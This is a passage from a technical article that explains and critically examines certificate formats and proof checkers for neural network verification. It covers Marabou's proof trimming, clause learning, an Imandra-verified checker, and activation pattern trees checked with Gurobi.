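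Plain dependency analysis solves the most queries, which is odd because the other two methods produce smaller certificates. Isac and colleagues don't explain this. The extra data needed to compare and rank lemmas may take up more memory during the search than the additional deletions free. For users short of memory, dependency analysis alone looks like the better choice on this benchmark.

The same effect is weaker on SafeNLP. Greedy removal raises UNSAT answers from 196 to 219 and lowers queries that run out of memory from 272 to 208, but timeouts rise from 13 to 54. Even trimmed certificates are too large for 2 GB of memory on about a fifth of the benchmark's 1,080 queries. One CERSYVE query ran out of memory with every method.

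On CORA, where memory was not the problem, the number of UNSAT answers rose from 107 to 122 even though verification became slower. Isac and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to faster checking, so the 5-hour limit presumably covers checking as well as verification.

Trimming didn't help on MaxLeaky, where Marabou gave 163 UNSAT answers without it and between 160 and 162 with it. The certificates shrank by only 37%, and the bookkeeping uses memory even when there is little to delete. When Isac and colleagues ran Marabou with the new data structures but without any analysis, the number of queries that ran out of memory rose from one to five. Greedy removal reduced it only to three.

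### What the averages leave out

Isac and colleagues averaged only over queries that every method solved. On ACAS Xu this excludes all 57 queries that ran out of memory without trimming, which probably have the largest certificates. The average of 302,021 vectors is therefore likely too low for the whole benchmark. Nobody has published the size of the trimmed certificates for the 25 additional UNSAT answers, and it is unknown whether trimming removes a larger or smaller share of those certificates.

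For MaxLeaky, the stated rule for selecting queries doesn't match the published counts. Of the 165 queries that aren't SAT, each method left at most 5 unsolved, so at least 145 were UNSAT with every method, but the comparison covers only 99. Perhaps it leaves out queries that preprocessing settled, since they have no certificate to measure.

The ACAS Xu checking times also overstate the effect of trimming. With the new data structures and no analysis, the certificates had the same number of vectors as before, but checking time fell 30%, from 66.4 to 46.6 seconds. On SafeNLP, the same change raised checking time by 32%. These shifts could come from how the program stores its data or from variation between runs.

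Compared with the run with the new data structures, greedy removal cuts ACAS Xu checking time by 83% and the number of vectors by 82%. The two percentages are similarly close on CORA. This weakens Isac and colleagues' guess that trimming mostly keeps sparse vectors. The CERSYVE results still fit that guess, because checking time falls by 81% there while the number of vectors falls by only 69%.

In the published averages, dependency analysis shrinks certificates the most on ACAS Xu, by 5.1-fold, and the next largest reduction is 3.2-fold. Greedy removal raises the maximum to 5.7-fold. These reductions are smaller than the "order of magnitude across multiple benchmarks" claimed in the paper's conclusion. Only checking time comes close to a tenfold reduction, falling 8.5-fold on ACAS Xu, and part of that reduction comes from the data structures.

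The claimed running-time overhead needs a smaller correction. In the published abstract, Isac and colleagues report an overhead of 7% to 20% for their best-performing algorithm. This range matches the results for ranked removal on five benchmarks, but on MaxLeaky, verification became 1.4% faster. For greedy removal they report an overhead of 5% to 24%, but the measured changes in running time range from a 2% decrease to a 24% increase.

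Both ranges also reflect the new data structures, which sped up verification on most benchmarks. Compared with the run that had those structures but did no analysis, greedy removal adds 5% to 29% to the running time, which is a better estimate of the algorithm's own overhead. On all six benchmarks, this overhead is in addition to the time needed to produce an untrimmed certificate, because the baseline already produced one.

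### Learning from refuted leaves

Trimming shortens only the record of a search. PICID, the verifier introduced in the previous section, uses the same kind of analysis to avoid parts of the search itself. A SAT solver, a program for formulas made up of true-or-false variables, chooses the case splits. It has one variable per ReLU neuron, which represents whether the neuron is active. Each time Marabou refutes a leaf, it returns a *conflict clause*, which rules out a combination of phases for the rest of the search.

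The simplest conflict clause lists every split on the path to a leaf and excludes only that leaf. A proof vector often gives a shorter clause, because it may not use the bounds from every split. In the toy query, suppose the verifier splits on neurons 2 and 3 and refutes the leaf where both are inactive. The vector uses b₃ ≤ 0, which holds because neuron 3 is inactive, but nothing that depends on the phase of neuron 2. The clause therefore requires neuron 3 to be active, and the solver can skip the leaf where neuron 2 is active and neuron 3 is inactive.

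The reduction can be large. If ten splits lead to a leaf and the leaf's vector uses only four of them, the clause excludes all 64 combinations of phases for the other six neurons. If the vector depends on lemmas, the verifier also traces the lemmas' vectors and adds the phases they rely on to the clause.

In a version of the PICID paper from March 2025, Isac and colleagues compared several kinds of clauses on the Robotics benchmark. Average solving times for the 214 UNSAT queries were:

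| Method | Average time |
|---|---|
| Marabou without clauses | 8.3 s |
| Clauses that list every split | 3.2 s |
| Clauses from the LP solver Gurobi | 3.1 s |
| Clauses from proof vectors | 2.3 s |

The version whose clauses list every split already achieves most of the gain. All three versions with clauses also use two techniques from SAT solving. One gives priority to splits on neurons that appear often in recent clauses, and the other occasionally restarts the search while keeping the clauses. These techniques and the SAT solver's own reasoning probably explain most of the improvement. Proof vectors cut the remaining time by another 26%.

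On ACAS Xu, with limits of 64 GB and 30 hours, Marabou solved 175 of 180 queries without clauses and all 180 with them. Among queries that every version solved, the average time for UNSAT answers fell from 8,432 to 3,246 seconds with clauses from proof vectors, and to 2,806 seconds when Isac and colleagues added the two SAT techniques. They also tried to shorten the clauses by testing whether the same vector still refuted the leaf with fewer phases fixed, but this raised the average to 3,540 seconds.

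The Marabou versions in these comparisons lack the components that don't yet work with proof production, and this can make them much slower. In a third experiment, on 1,020 UNSAT queries about patterns of neuron activity, Marabou with clause learning took 430 seconds on average, while Marabou with all its usual optimisations but no clause learning took 10 seconds. Isac and colleagues think the narrow input ranges in these queries suited one of the missing components, symbolic bound tightening.

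The March 2025 evaluation doesn't measure certificate sizes or checking times, so the effect on certificates is unknown. If clauses let the verifier skip leaves, the certificate needs fewer proof vectors. But it must also justify each clause and include the SAT solver's reasoning about the clauses, which a plain search tree doesn't need. PICID limits this growth by writing a lemma only after the analysis finds that a clause depends on it. The threefold speedup in solving makes a smaller certificate plausible, but solving time also depends on how long each leaf takes.

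### Certifying a smaller network

Elboher and colleagues propose reducing the query before the search begins. Their certificate has two parts. One is an ordinary certificate, from Marabou for example, which shows that a smaller, *abstract* network satisfies the property. The other shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original, so an UNSAT answer for the abstract network also holds for the original.

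They build the abstract network with CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that shares its name with the benchmark. CORA computes a range for every neuron, removes groups of neurons with similar ranges, and accounts for their influence by turning the biases in the next layer (the constants added to the weighted sums) into intervals. In one example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and feed the output neuron with weights 1, 1 and −5. CORA removes all three and adds the interval [−0.55, −0.45] to the output neuron's bias.

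The same example shows why this step needs its own certificate. When Elboher and colleagues turn the abstract network into a Marabou query, they write the bias interval as [−0.05, 0.45], but that is the range they had given for the network's output. With this interval and only the two remaining neurons, the query would give an output of at least 0.6 for an input on which the original network outputs 0.2, so an UNSAT answer would prove nothing about the original network. A checker that recomputed the interval from the removed neurons' ranges and weights would detect the mistake.

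This part of the certificate should take little computation to check. The checker receives both networks and, for each layer, confirms that the remaining weights match and that the interval is right. It doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge or search for anything, so the work grows with the size of the network rather than the number of case splits.

The savings would come from the Marabou part. Removing half the neurons roughly halves the length of every proof vector and also reduces the number of possible splits. But the intervals allow outputs that the original network can't produce, and ruling those out may take additional splits. Sometimes they can't be ruled out, and the abstract query has a solution that the original query lacks. The method then restores some neurons and tries again with the larger network.

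A verifier first solves each abstract query without producing a certificate, which avoids writing certificates for failed attempts. Any verifier can do this first run, including fast ones that can't produce certificates. If the answer is UNSAT, a verifier like Marabou solves the query again and writes the certificate, so the last abstract network is verified twice. Elboher and colleagues expect considerably smaller certificates overall, but they have published only the design, without an implementation or measurements.

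## A formally verified checker for Marabou certificates

A certificate is only as trustworthy as its checker, and Marabou's own checker is an unverified C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. To remove both weaknesses, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, a functional programming language and theorem prover, and presented it in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). By 2025 they had fully proved its core correct. The replacement is about 150 to 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker, depending on the version and the benchmark.

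### Exact numbers and proven code

A vector refutes a leaf if the largest value of a weighted sum is negative, and rounding can flip the sign of that value. Suppose the sum has the terms 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and −0.5. Its true value is 0.5, so the vector refutes nothing. But double-precision numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, and a checker that adds from left to right gets −0.5 and wrongly accepts the leaf as refuted. Terms this large should be rare, but the Imandra checker avoids rounding by computing with exact fractions. A vector can still be wrong because Marabou computes it in floating point, but the checker adds no rounding errors.

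Imandra runs programs written in a subset of OCaml and can prove statements about them. The proof is therefore about the program that runs, not a separate mathematical model of it. Imandra can also export the checker as ordinary OCaml code, which a standard compiler optimises.

### What the proof covers

The main theorem of *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the search tree, so it has to cover leaves and case splits.

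For leaves, it uses a version of the Farkas lemma in which every equation has the form p = 0 and every bound has the form q ≥ 0, for example u − x ≥ 0. A refutation is a weighted sum of the p's and q's that equals a negative constant, where the weights on the q's are non-negative. If the query had a solution, the p terms would sum to 0 and the q terms to at least 0, so the total couldn't be negative.

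Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, show how to turn one of Marabou's proof vectors into such a refutation. The vector supplies the weights for the equations, and each variable in the resulting expression then needs one bound, weighted by the size of its coefficient. In the toy network from the first section, the leaf's vector gives −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y. The bounds add

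(f₁ − 0) + (0 − b₃) + 2(f₂ − 0) + 4(f₃ − 0) + 2(−1 − y).

All variables cancel, which leaves −2, the value that the original form of the lemma gave.

For case splits, the proof shows that every solution of a node's query also satisfies one of the two child queries. The printed lemma mistakenly sets the upper bound of the neuron's input b to 0 in the active phase, which would exclude every positive input. The program correctly sets the lower bound to 0. Imandra could not have proved the lemma as printed.

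The theorem doesn't guarantee that the checker accepts every valid certificate. At a split, the published code overwrites the old bounds even if they were tighter. In the two-neuron chain from the first section, f₂ must be at least 0.25, so the branch where the second neuron is inactive contradicts this bound directly. The code replaces 0.25 with 0, which removes the contradiction. The checker then needs a vector that uses the equation y = f₂ to refute the leaf. Overwriting bounds can therefore cause the checker to reject a valid certificate, but not to accept a wrong one.

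The theorem also doesn't show that the equations and bounds the checker receives describe the right network. That depends on Marabou's preprocessing and on the code that reads the file.

### Certificates with and without lemmas

The verified checker handles ReLU networks and two kinds of splits, one on a neuron's phase and one on whether a variable lies above or below a constant. Its treatment of lemmas changed from version to version:

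- In 2023, users could choose between checking every lemma and accepting the lemmas' bounds on trust. Desmartin and colleagues had proved some facts of linear algebra but not the correctness of the checker.
- In 2024, the checker verified lemmas using eight rules, up from five. Each rule had its own correctness proof, as did the Farkas lemma, but no theorem covered the whole program.
- In 2025, a theorem covered the whole checking algorithm, but only for certificates without lemmas. Code for checking lemmas existed, but its correctness proof was still future work.

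The researchers switched off Marabou's proofs of ReLU-based tightenings for the 2025 experiments. The published checking function doesn't use lemmas in the tree, so the leaf vectors it accepted can't have depended on them. Isac and colleagues list support for lemma proofs as future work in their paper on trimming.

This excludes most of the certificates that Marabou normally writes. Marabou can work without lemmas, but it then needs more case splits, and the researchers describe lemmas as key to solving larger queries. The verified checker could accept a trimmed certificate only if trimming removed every lemma, as it can for the toy network.

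### Timings

The table shows average times per certificate. None of the three papers names the hardware.

| Version | Benchmark | Certificates | Lemmas | Solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ACAS Xu | 5 | checked | not reported | 7.8 s | 1,183 s | 150× |
| 2024 | Robot navigation | 90 | checked | 0.92 s | 0.05 s | 106 s | 2,100× |
| 2025 | Vehicle collisions | 276 | none | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s | 8,200× |
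| 2025 | Robot navigation | 180 | none | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s | 890× |

The vehicle benchmark uses a network with 137 ReLU neurons that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The robot controller in the 2025 runs has 32 ReLU neurons. The last three slowdowns are rough because the published C++ times have only one significant digit. For example, the slowdown listed as 8,200 could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 9,900.

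*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* gives a much smaller slowdown, 4.56 to 4.76. This is the ratio of checking time to Marabou's solving time, so solving a query and then checking the answer takes 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. In 2024, the checking ratio was about 115.

The 2025 averages also leave out the largest certificates. The researchers timed only certificates smaller than 5 MB, which excluded 17 of the 293 that Marabou produced for the vehicle benchmark and 33 of the 213 for robot navigation.

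In each row, both checkers ran on the same certificates, so the slowdowns are fair comparisons. But the 2025 slowdowns come from certificates without lemmas, so they can't be applied to the C++ times in the trimming experiments, where most vectors belonged to lemmas. The 2023 slowdown suits those times better, although it comes from five certificates. At 150 times the C++ time, an average untrimmed ACAS Xu certificate would take about 2.8 hours to check and a trimmed one about 20 minutes. Marabou took about 5 minutes to solve such a query.

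### Where the time goes

The 2023 paper has the only experiment that varies one cause at a time. Desmartin and colleagues stored vectors in two ways. A *list* is a chain in which the program reaches the 400th entry by stepping through the 399 before it, while the C++ checker can go directly to any entry of an array. A *map* is a search tree that stores only non-zero entries and finds each one in a few steps. They ran the extracted OCaml code with both, and with lemma checks on and off. Times are in seconds:

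| Network and property | C++, full check | Lists, lemmas trusted | Lists, full check | Maps, lemmas trusted | Maps, full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15.1 | 4,785 |
| N(2,9), 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11.2 | 8,818 |
| N(3,7), 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25.0 | 1,639 |
| N(5,7), 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50.4 | 12,276 |
| N(5,9), 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 30.6 | 6,265 |

With lists, checking lemmas takes about 80% of the checker's running time on all five certificates. When the checker accepts the lemmas without checking them, it runs 11 to 18 times faster with maps than with lists on four of the certificates. Both versions use exact arithmetic, so this difference comes from the data structure alone.

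The checker is slower with maps than with lists when it has to check lemmas; the paper's closing remark reverses this. The map version took longest, 3.4 hours, on the certificate that the C++ checker finished fastest, which suggests that the delay comes from an avoidable inefficiency in the map version. The paper's statement that every example took less than 40 minutes is true only for lists.

When it uses maps and trusts the lemmas, the Imandra checker takes two to three times as long as the C++ checker on four certificates and 20 times as long on the fifth. But the C++ checker's time includes checking the lemmas. If that also takes up 80% of its time, the Imandra checker takes roughly 10 to 15 times as long on the leaves alone for the first four certificates.

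No one has measured separately how much exact arithmetic slows the checker, which would require a floating-point version of the same OCaml program. There is reason to think the slowdown is moderate. Exact fractions get longer when they are multiplied, and each term in a leaf's check is the product of a multiplier, an equation's coefficient and a bound. If each of these three numbers has up to 17 decimal digits, the product has up to 51, which fits in three 64-bit machine words. Adding fractions can also lengthen them, because it requires a common denominator. But the fractions don't keep growing from one lemma to the next, because the checker uses the bound stored in the certificate instead of the fraction it has just computed.

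The later versions may have added extra computation. The 2023 checker looked up one bound for each variable. The 2025 algorithm turns every bound into a polynomial with a coefficient for every variable, and nearly all the coefficients are zero. The vehicle network has at least 411 variables, so its bounds produce at least 822 polynomials with 412 coefficients each, or about 340,000 numbers. If the program builds them all at every leaf, as the published algorithm suggests, this could explain much of the larger slowdown. The researchers believe that exact arithmetic and data structures are responsible, and that better structures would make the checker much faster, but they leave the analysis to future work.

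They also didn't measure the time to start the program and parse the certificate, a JSON text file. The 2025 times are consistent with a fixed overhead, because the C++ checker took ten times as long on the robot certificates as on the vehicle certificates, while the Imandra checker took only 8% longer. The researchers suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, whatever the size of the network. Alternatively, start-up may take up most of Imandra's time, or storing all those zeros may make the larger vehicle network disproportionately slow to check. Two benchmarks aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

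According to *Imarabou*, the software's documentation (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the checker can run either inside Imandra or as extracted OCaml. Only the 2023 paper specifies which of the two the researchers timed, so it is unclear how they ran the checker in 2024 and 2025.

### Is it worth the price?

The researchers argue for verifying the checker because users would otherwise have to trust unproven code. Attackers can exploit numerical errors in verifiers, and a certificate offers limited protection if the checker has similar weaknesses. Unlike Marabou, the checker is small enough to prove correct. A verified checker would also let other theorem provers use Marabou's answers in proofs about larger systems, such as a vehicle with a neural network as one component. It doesn't need an LP solver, whereas the checker for activation pattern trees relies on a commercial one.

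This case is convincing for small certificates. Even a slowdown by a factor of 8,200 means waiting only 25 seconds for an answer that may have to hold for years.

For large certificates, a fast floating-point checker that passes only its failed leaves to an exact solver looks more practical. In the 2022 ACAS Xu experiment, repairing the 77 failed leaves took at most 26 minutes. Exact arithmetic has also made no difference to any published result. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues planned to look for certificates on which rounding errors make the C++ checker give a wrong result. The two later papers report none, and both checkers accepted all 546 certificates tested there.

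If the fast checker wrongly accepts a leaf, as in the example with 10¹⁶, this approach never sends it to the exact solver. A safety margin would fix this. When a program adds n numbers in double precision, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their absolute values. In the example, this limit is almost 7, so a result of −0.5 is too close to zero to trust, and the leaf should go to the exact solver. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 10,000, the limit is about 10⁻⁹, and the results for most real refutations are probably much further from zero than that. Greedy trimming would bring more results close to the limit.

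A margin protects only against rounding errors. If the C++ checker has a bug in how it matches splits to neurons, for instance, it could accept a tree with a missing case, and even exact arithmetic on the leaves would not reveal the mistake. The proof in Imandra rules out this kind of error. Verified code could check the structure of the tree while floating-point code with a margin checks the vectors, which account for most of the computation. The floating-point code would still have to be trusted or verified separately.

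## Activation pattern trees: small certificates that the checker must solve again

Marabou's certificates store a proof vector for every lemma and nearly every leaf. Duong and colleagues' format, APTP, records only the case splits that lead to each leaf, so their checker, APTPchecker, has to prove that the leaf has no solution. Any verifier that splits on ReLU neurons can write such a certificate, however it refutes its leaves. That includes αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which use fast bound-tightening methods like those Marabou has to switch off when it produces proofs.

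### A certificate with four leaves

Duong and colleagues illustrate the format with a network of two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs. The property is that y₁ > y₂ whenever x₁ is between −2 and 2 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The verifier splits on neuron 4 and refutes the inactive case immediately. In the active case it splits on neuron 2, again refutes the inactive case, and then splits on neuron 1 and refutes both cases. The certificate lists four leaves:

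| Splits leading to the leaf | Activation patterns covered |
|---|---|
| 4 inactive | 8 |
| 4 active, 2 inactive | 4 |
| 4 active, 2 active, 1 active | 2 |
| 4 active, 2 active, 1 inactive | 2 |

Four neurons have 16 possible patterns of active and inactive, and the leaves cover each pattern once. Neuron 3 doesn't appear because the verifier never split on it.

The rest of the file declares the variables and repeats the input ranges and the output condition, in a text notation modelled on the input language of SMT solvers. It contains no bounds on the hidden neurons and no weights or biases, which the checker reads from the network's file.

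The paper gives no file sizes, but we can estimate them from the notation. Each split in a leaf's entry takes about 14 bytes if neuron numbers have four digits. A list of 100 leaves then takes about 10 kB if the tree is balanced, and about 70 kB if every split has a leaf on one side, as in the example. The input ranges can take more space than the tree. A small colour image has 3,072 input values, and declaring and bounding them all takes nearly 300 kB. By comparison, a single dense Marabou vector for a network with 3,072 ReLU neurons and 10 outputs takes 49 kB.

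Deep trees are less compact because each leaf's entry repeats the whole path from the root. A tree with 10,000 leaves at an average depth of 100 would take about 14 MB, but writing each split once would take well under 1 MB. Duong and colleagues chose to list the leaves separately so that a checker can easily divide the work among processors.

Writing the certificate should add very little work for the verifier, which already has the path to each leaf in memory. Duong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but give no figure. Their charts show the verifier's time alone and the combined time for verifying, writing and checking, so the time spent writing can't be separated from the time spent checking.

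The larger benefit is that the verifier can keep all its optimisations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists cutting planes among the methods of αβ-CROWN. These are extra linear constraints that tighten its bounds without excluding any real solution. A certificate like Marabou's would have to include a justification for each cutting plane, but an activation pattern tree leaves them out.

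### How the checker refutes a leaf

APTPchecker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, with both phases present at every split. It then turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU neuron with input b, output f and bounds l ≤ b ≤ u, it adds a variable s that is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

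f ≥ b,  f ≥ 0,  f ≤ s·u,  f ≤ b − l·(1 − s)

Together, the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If s is 1, the last constraint becomes f ≤ b, so f equals b and the neuron is active. If s is 0, the third constraint makes f equal to 0, so f ≥ b requires b to be at most 0 and the neuron is inactive.

For each leaf, the checker adds the leaf's splits, which fix some of the s variables, and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to check whether the program has a solution. The checker accepts the certificate if Gurobi finds no solution for any leaf, and rejects it if Gurobi finds one.

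When the checker refuses a certificate, Gurobi's solution includes an input that violates the property, apart from rounding, because the encoding is exact. The user can run that input through the network to check the violation. But a user can't tell from a faulty Marabou vector whether the answer was wrong.

Duong and colleagues write in their correctness argument that each leaf reduces to a simple linear program. This holds only if the splits and bounds fix the phase of every neuron, but in their measurements hundreds of neurons usually remain undecided. Gurobi then has to run its own branch and bound inside the leaf. It starts by letting s be a fraction, which loosens the constraints. For a neuron with l = −2 and u = 3, an input of b = 0 should give an output of 0, but s = 0.4 allows any output up to 1.2. If this slack permits a violation of the property, Gurobi must split on s, and the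 certificate does not include these splits.

The tree is therefore closer to a set of hints than to a full proof. Even a certificate with no splits would be valid for any UNSAT query, but Gurobi would then have to solve the whole query. According to Isac and colleagues, giving every UNSAT answer a polynomial-size certificate would prove NP = coNP, a major open problem. Small trees don't conflict with this result, because it assumes that the check takes polynomial time, and checking a tree involves solving MILPs, which is NP-hard.

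### Three ways to reduce the work

APTPchecker's *stabilization* step looks for neurons that are always active or always inactive within the allowed inputs. It estimates bounds layer by layer, then solves optimisation problems to tighten the lower or upper bounds of neurons that remain undecided. Settling a neuron removes one s variable. The checker does this once for the whole query. Duong and colleagues suggest repeating it in separate parts of the tree, where the splits would settle more neurons.

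This step also has to be correct. If the checker computed a bound that was too tight, the program would exclude behavior the network can produce, and Gurobi could wrongly find a leaf infeasible.

*Pruning* tries to replace several leaves with one node further up the tree. After refuting a leaf, the checker tests its parent, which has one fewer split. If the parent has no solution, nothing below it has one either, and the checker skips the other branch. In the example, after refuting the leaf where neurons 4, 2 and 1 are all active, the checker tests the case where 4 and 2 are active. If this has no solution, it can skip the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive. The checker continues up the tree until it meets a stopping criterion, which the paper doesn't specify.

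The criterion presumably limits how much computation Gurobi can use. If the UNSAT answer is right, no node of the tree has a solution. With an exact encoding, the test of a parent can therefore fail only by taking too long.

Pruning is also a form of trimming, but it removes leaves, whereas Marabou's trimming deletes lemmas and keeps every leaf. The nodes where the checker stopped are the leaves of a smaller complete tree, which the checker could save as a shorter certificate, though the paper doesn't describe doing this. The saved tree would have fewer leaves, but they would be harder to check.

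The checker can process leaves in parallel because no leaf depends on another. Duong and colleagues used a machine with 64 cores, but they report neither the number of processes nor the speedup.

They did measure the other two optimisations. Pruning alone raised the number of problems solved within the time limit by 5%, and stabilization alone by 36%. Together they raised it by 46%, to 363 problems, so the checker must have solved about 249 without them. As Duong and colleagues point out, 46% is more than the sum of the separate gains. It is only slightly more than the 43% that would result if the two gains multiplied, a difference of fewer than ten problems.

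Without the two optimisations, most trees had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 were larger and the largest had over 10,000. With them, the checker never had to solve more than 1,000 subproblems for one query, and the most common number of undecided neurons in a subproblem fell from about 400 to about 100.

### Results on 400 problems

The benchmark has 16 image classifiers. Eight are fully connected, with 64 to 3,072 neurons, and eight are convolutional, with 320 to 3,920 neurons. For each network, Duong and colleagues randomly sampled local robustness properties until they had 25 that were UNSAT. These properties require that small changes to an image don't change its classification. Some verifier must have solved each of the 400 problems before it entered the benchmark, so the benchmark excludes problems that no verifier could solve at the time.

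The experiments exclude ACAS Xu because verifiers can solve it without splitting on neurons, so the results can't be compared directly with the Marabou measurements on ACAS Xu. The experiments also exclude residual networks, which the checker doesn't yet support.

A problem counted as solved if verifying it, writing the certificate and checking it took at most 1,000 seconds altogether:

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total |
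|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

Much of this gap may come from the verifiers rather than the checkers. NeuralSAT ran on a machine with a GPU and is much faster than Marabou, so more of the 1,000 seconds remained for checking.

Duong and colleagues also tested two configurations each of NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN. These verified between 337 and 400 problems, and APTPchecker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the answers. The two percentages are the ends of a range over all four configurations, and the paper doesn't list which configuration had which rate. Their conference slides show only one configuration per verifier and repeat the two percentages, which makes it look as if each verifier had its own rate.

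Certifying 335 of 337 answers would give a rate of 99.4%, which no whole number out of 400 gives. This suggests that the configuration that verified all 400 problems had a lower rate. That is plausible, because a verifier that solves the hardest problems also produces the certificates that are hardest to check.

The failures appear to be timeouts, as the paper mentions no certificate that the checker rejected because a leaf had a solution. Failures were more common on problems with many undecided neurons. Some small trees also failed, because the MILPs at their leaves took too long to solve.

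For the best configuration of each verifier, the paper reports the size of the trees and the number of undecided neurons at the leaves:

| Verifier | Leaves, mean | Leaves, median | Undecided neurons, mean | Undecided neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| αβ-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

NeuralSAT's mean of 95 can't include the 17 large trees mentioned above, because their leaves total at least 42,000, or 105 for each of the 400 problems. The mean must come from a different configuration or count the nodes left after pruning. In the second case, the certificates that NeuralSAT wrote were larger than the mean in the table.

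Duong and colleagues conclude that αβ-CROWN produces larger trees with simpler leaves. They suggest making NeuralSAT split more often, so that a parallel checker has more but easier leaves to check. This would help only if αβ-CROWN's leaves are simpler because of its additional splits, which is doubtful. A tree with αβ-CROWN's median of 180 leaves has no path longer than 179 splits, but the two verifiers' median numbers of undecided neurons differ by 366. The difference may instead arise because the verifiers solved different sets of problems, or because a few very large trees on small networks dominate αβ-CROWN's figures.

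### Checking Marabou's own trees

Comparing the checkers alone requires certificates from the same searches. Duong and colleagues therefore also adapted Marabou to write activation pattern trees, and ran both checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. Their slides give Marabou's checker a mean time of 4 seconds, a median of 204 and a maximum of 785.

These figures are impossible as labelled. If the median were 204 seconds, half of the problems would take at least that long, and the mean would be at least 102. The labels for mean and median must have been swapped, which also fits the slides' comment that both checkers handle simple problems quickly. The corrected table is:

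| Checker | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| APTPchecker | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

According to the slides, the speedup is over 20 times on challenging problems. The corrected figures support this for the mean time (a ratio of about 23) and the maximum (about 21), but the two checkers take nearly the same time on a typical problem. Marabou's checker needed at most about 4 seconds on half of the problems, so it must have averaged about 400 seconds on the other half.

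Solving leaves again can be faster than checking stored refutations because Marabou's checker goes through every lemma, including those that no refutation uses, while APTPchecker ignores lemmas and can skip whole branches. Trimming would narrow the gap. On the CORA benchmark, it cut the time of Marabou's checker about sixfold. If these 54 certificates were untrimmed and trimming cut their checking time as much, the ratio of the mean times would fall from 23 to about 4. APTPchecker may also have used many cores, whereas Marabou's checker processes the tree one node at a time.

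More detailed certificates can also be quick to check. Isac and colleagues tested PICID on queries about fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits, with 512 to 1,024 neurons. Carcara, an independent checker for the Alethe format that uses exact arithmetic, took 9 seconds on average, compared with 58 seconds for solving. The average covers only UNSAT queries that Marabou could also solve, so it is little evidence about harder ones.

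Duong and colleagues do not report running APTPchecker on a certificate without any splits, an important baseline that would show how much the tree helps Gurobi. If Gurobi could solve most of the 54 problems from the root in about 9 seconds, the comparison would mainly show that Gurobi is faster than Marabou.

### Trusting the solver

APTPchecker has only about 800 lines of Python, but that count excludes Gurobi, a large closed-source solver that does most of the computation, in floating point. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf has no solution, the checker accepts the certificate and leaves no record that would reveal the mistake. Duong and colleagues answer that proof checkers commonly depend on a few external tools being correct, and that users could run several solvers on the same leaves.

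They also tested the checker's core with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program. They first cut the code to about 100 lines, removed the optimisations and replaced Gurobi with a simple stand-in. CrossHair confirmed the expected result on all 58 paths it explored before timing out. The conditions they printed cover how the checker combines the results for individual leaves, but not the translation of the network into a MILP, where mistakes seem more likely.

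Gurobi may also not be independent of the verifier. Ladner and colleagues list a Gurobi licence as a requirement for both αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and αβ-CROWN passes some smaller networks directly to a MILP solver. If a verifier and its checker use the same solver, the same fault can cause errors in both.

However, solving the leaves again is a strong test for most bugs in a verifier. αβ-CROWN mostly uses bound propagation on a GPU, which has little in common with Gurobi's algorithms. The checker also starts from the original network file, so it can catch errors in the verifier's preprocessing, whereas Marabou's certificates start after preprocessing.

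Such tests would be useful in the field's annual competition, where αβ-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth in July 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that shows it, but a tool that reports UNSAT earns 10 points without supplying a certificate. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong UNSAT answer, but only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

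Users who don't want to trust Gurobi could give the leaves to a solver that writes certificates. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes SCIP, an open-source MILP solver that can record its branch-and-bound search. A formally verified checker exists for these records, and writing and checking them takes no longer than solving the problem. They don't cover presolving, the simplifications that SCIP makes before its search begins. The records would restore the detail that activation pattern trees leave out. A verifier could write the small tree every time, and users could expand it into a full certificate only for the few answers that matter most.

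No independent group has reported measurements of the format. Isac and colleagues wanted to compare PICID with NeuralSAT's certificates, but technical problems kept them from generating or checking any. They expect NeuralSAT to be faster than PICID but to produce far less detailed certificates.

### Storing the verifier's own multipliers

A format between the two designs would store the numbers that a bound-propagation verifier has already computed at each leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* describes the kind of check this needs. If the constraints have the form Av ≤ b, then multipliers λ prove the bound gᵀv ≤ β when

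λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = gᵀ,  λᵀb ≤ β.

If the bound rules out every violation of the property, the checker can use the multipliers to refute the leaf without calling a solver, as it can with a Farkas vector.

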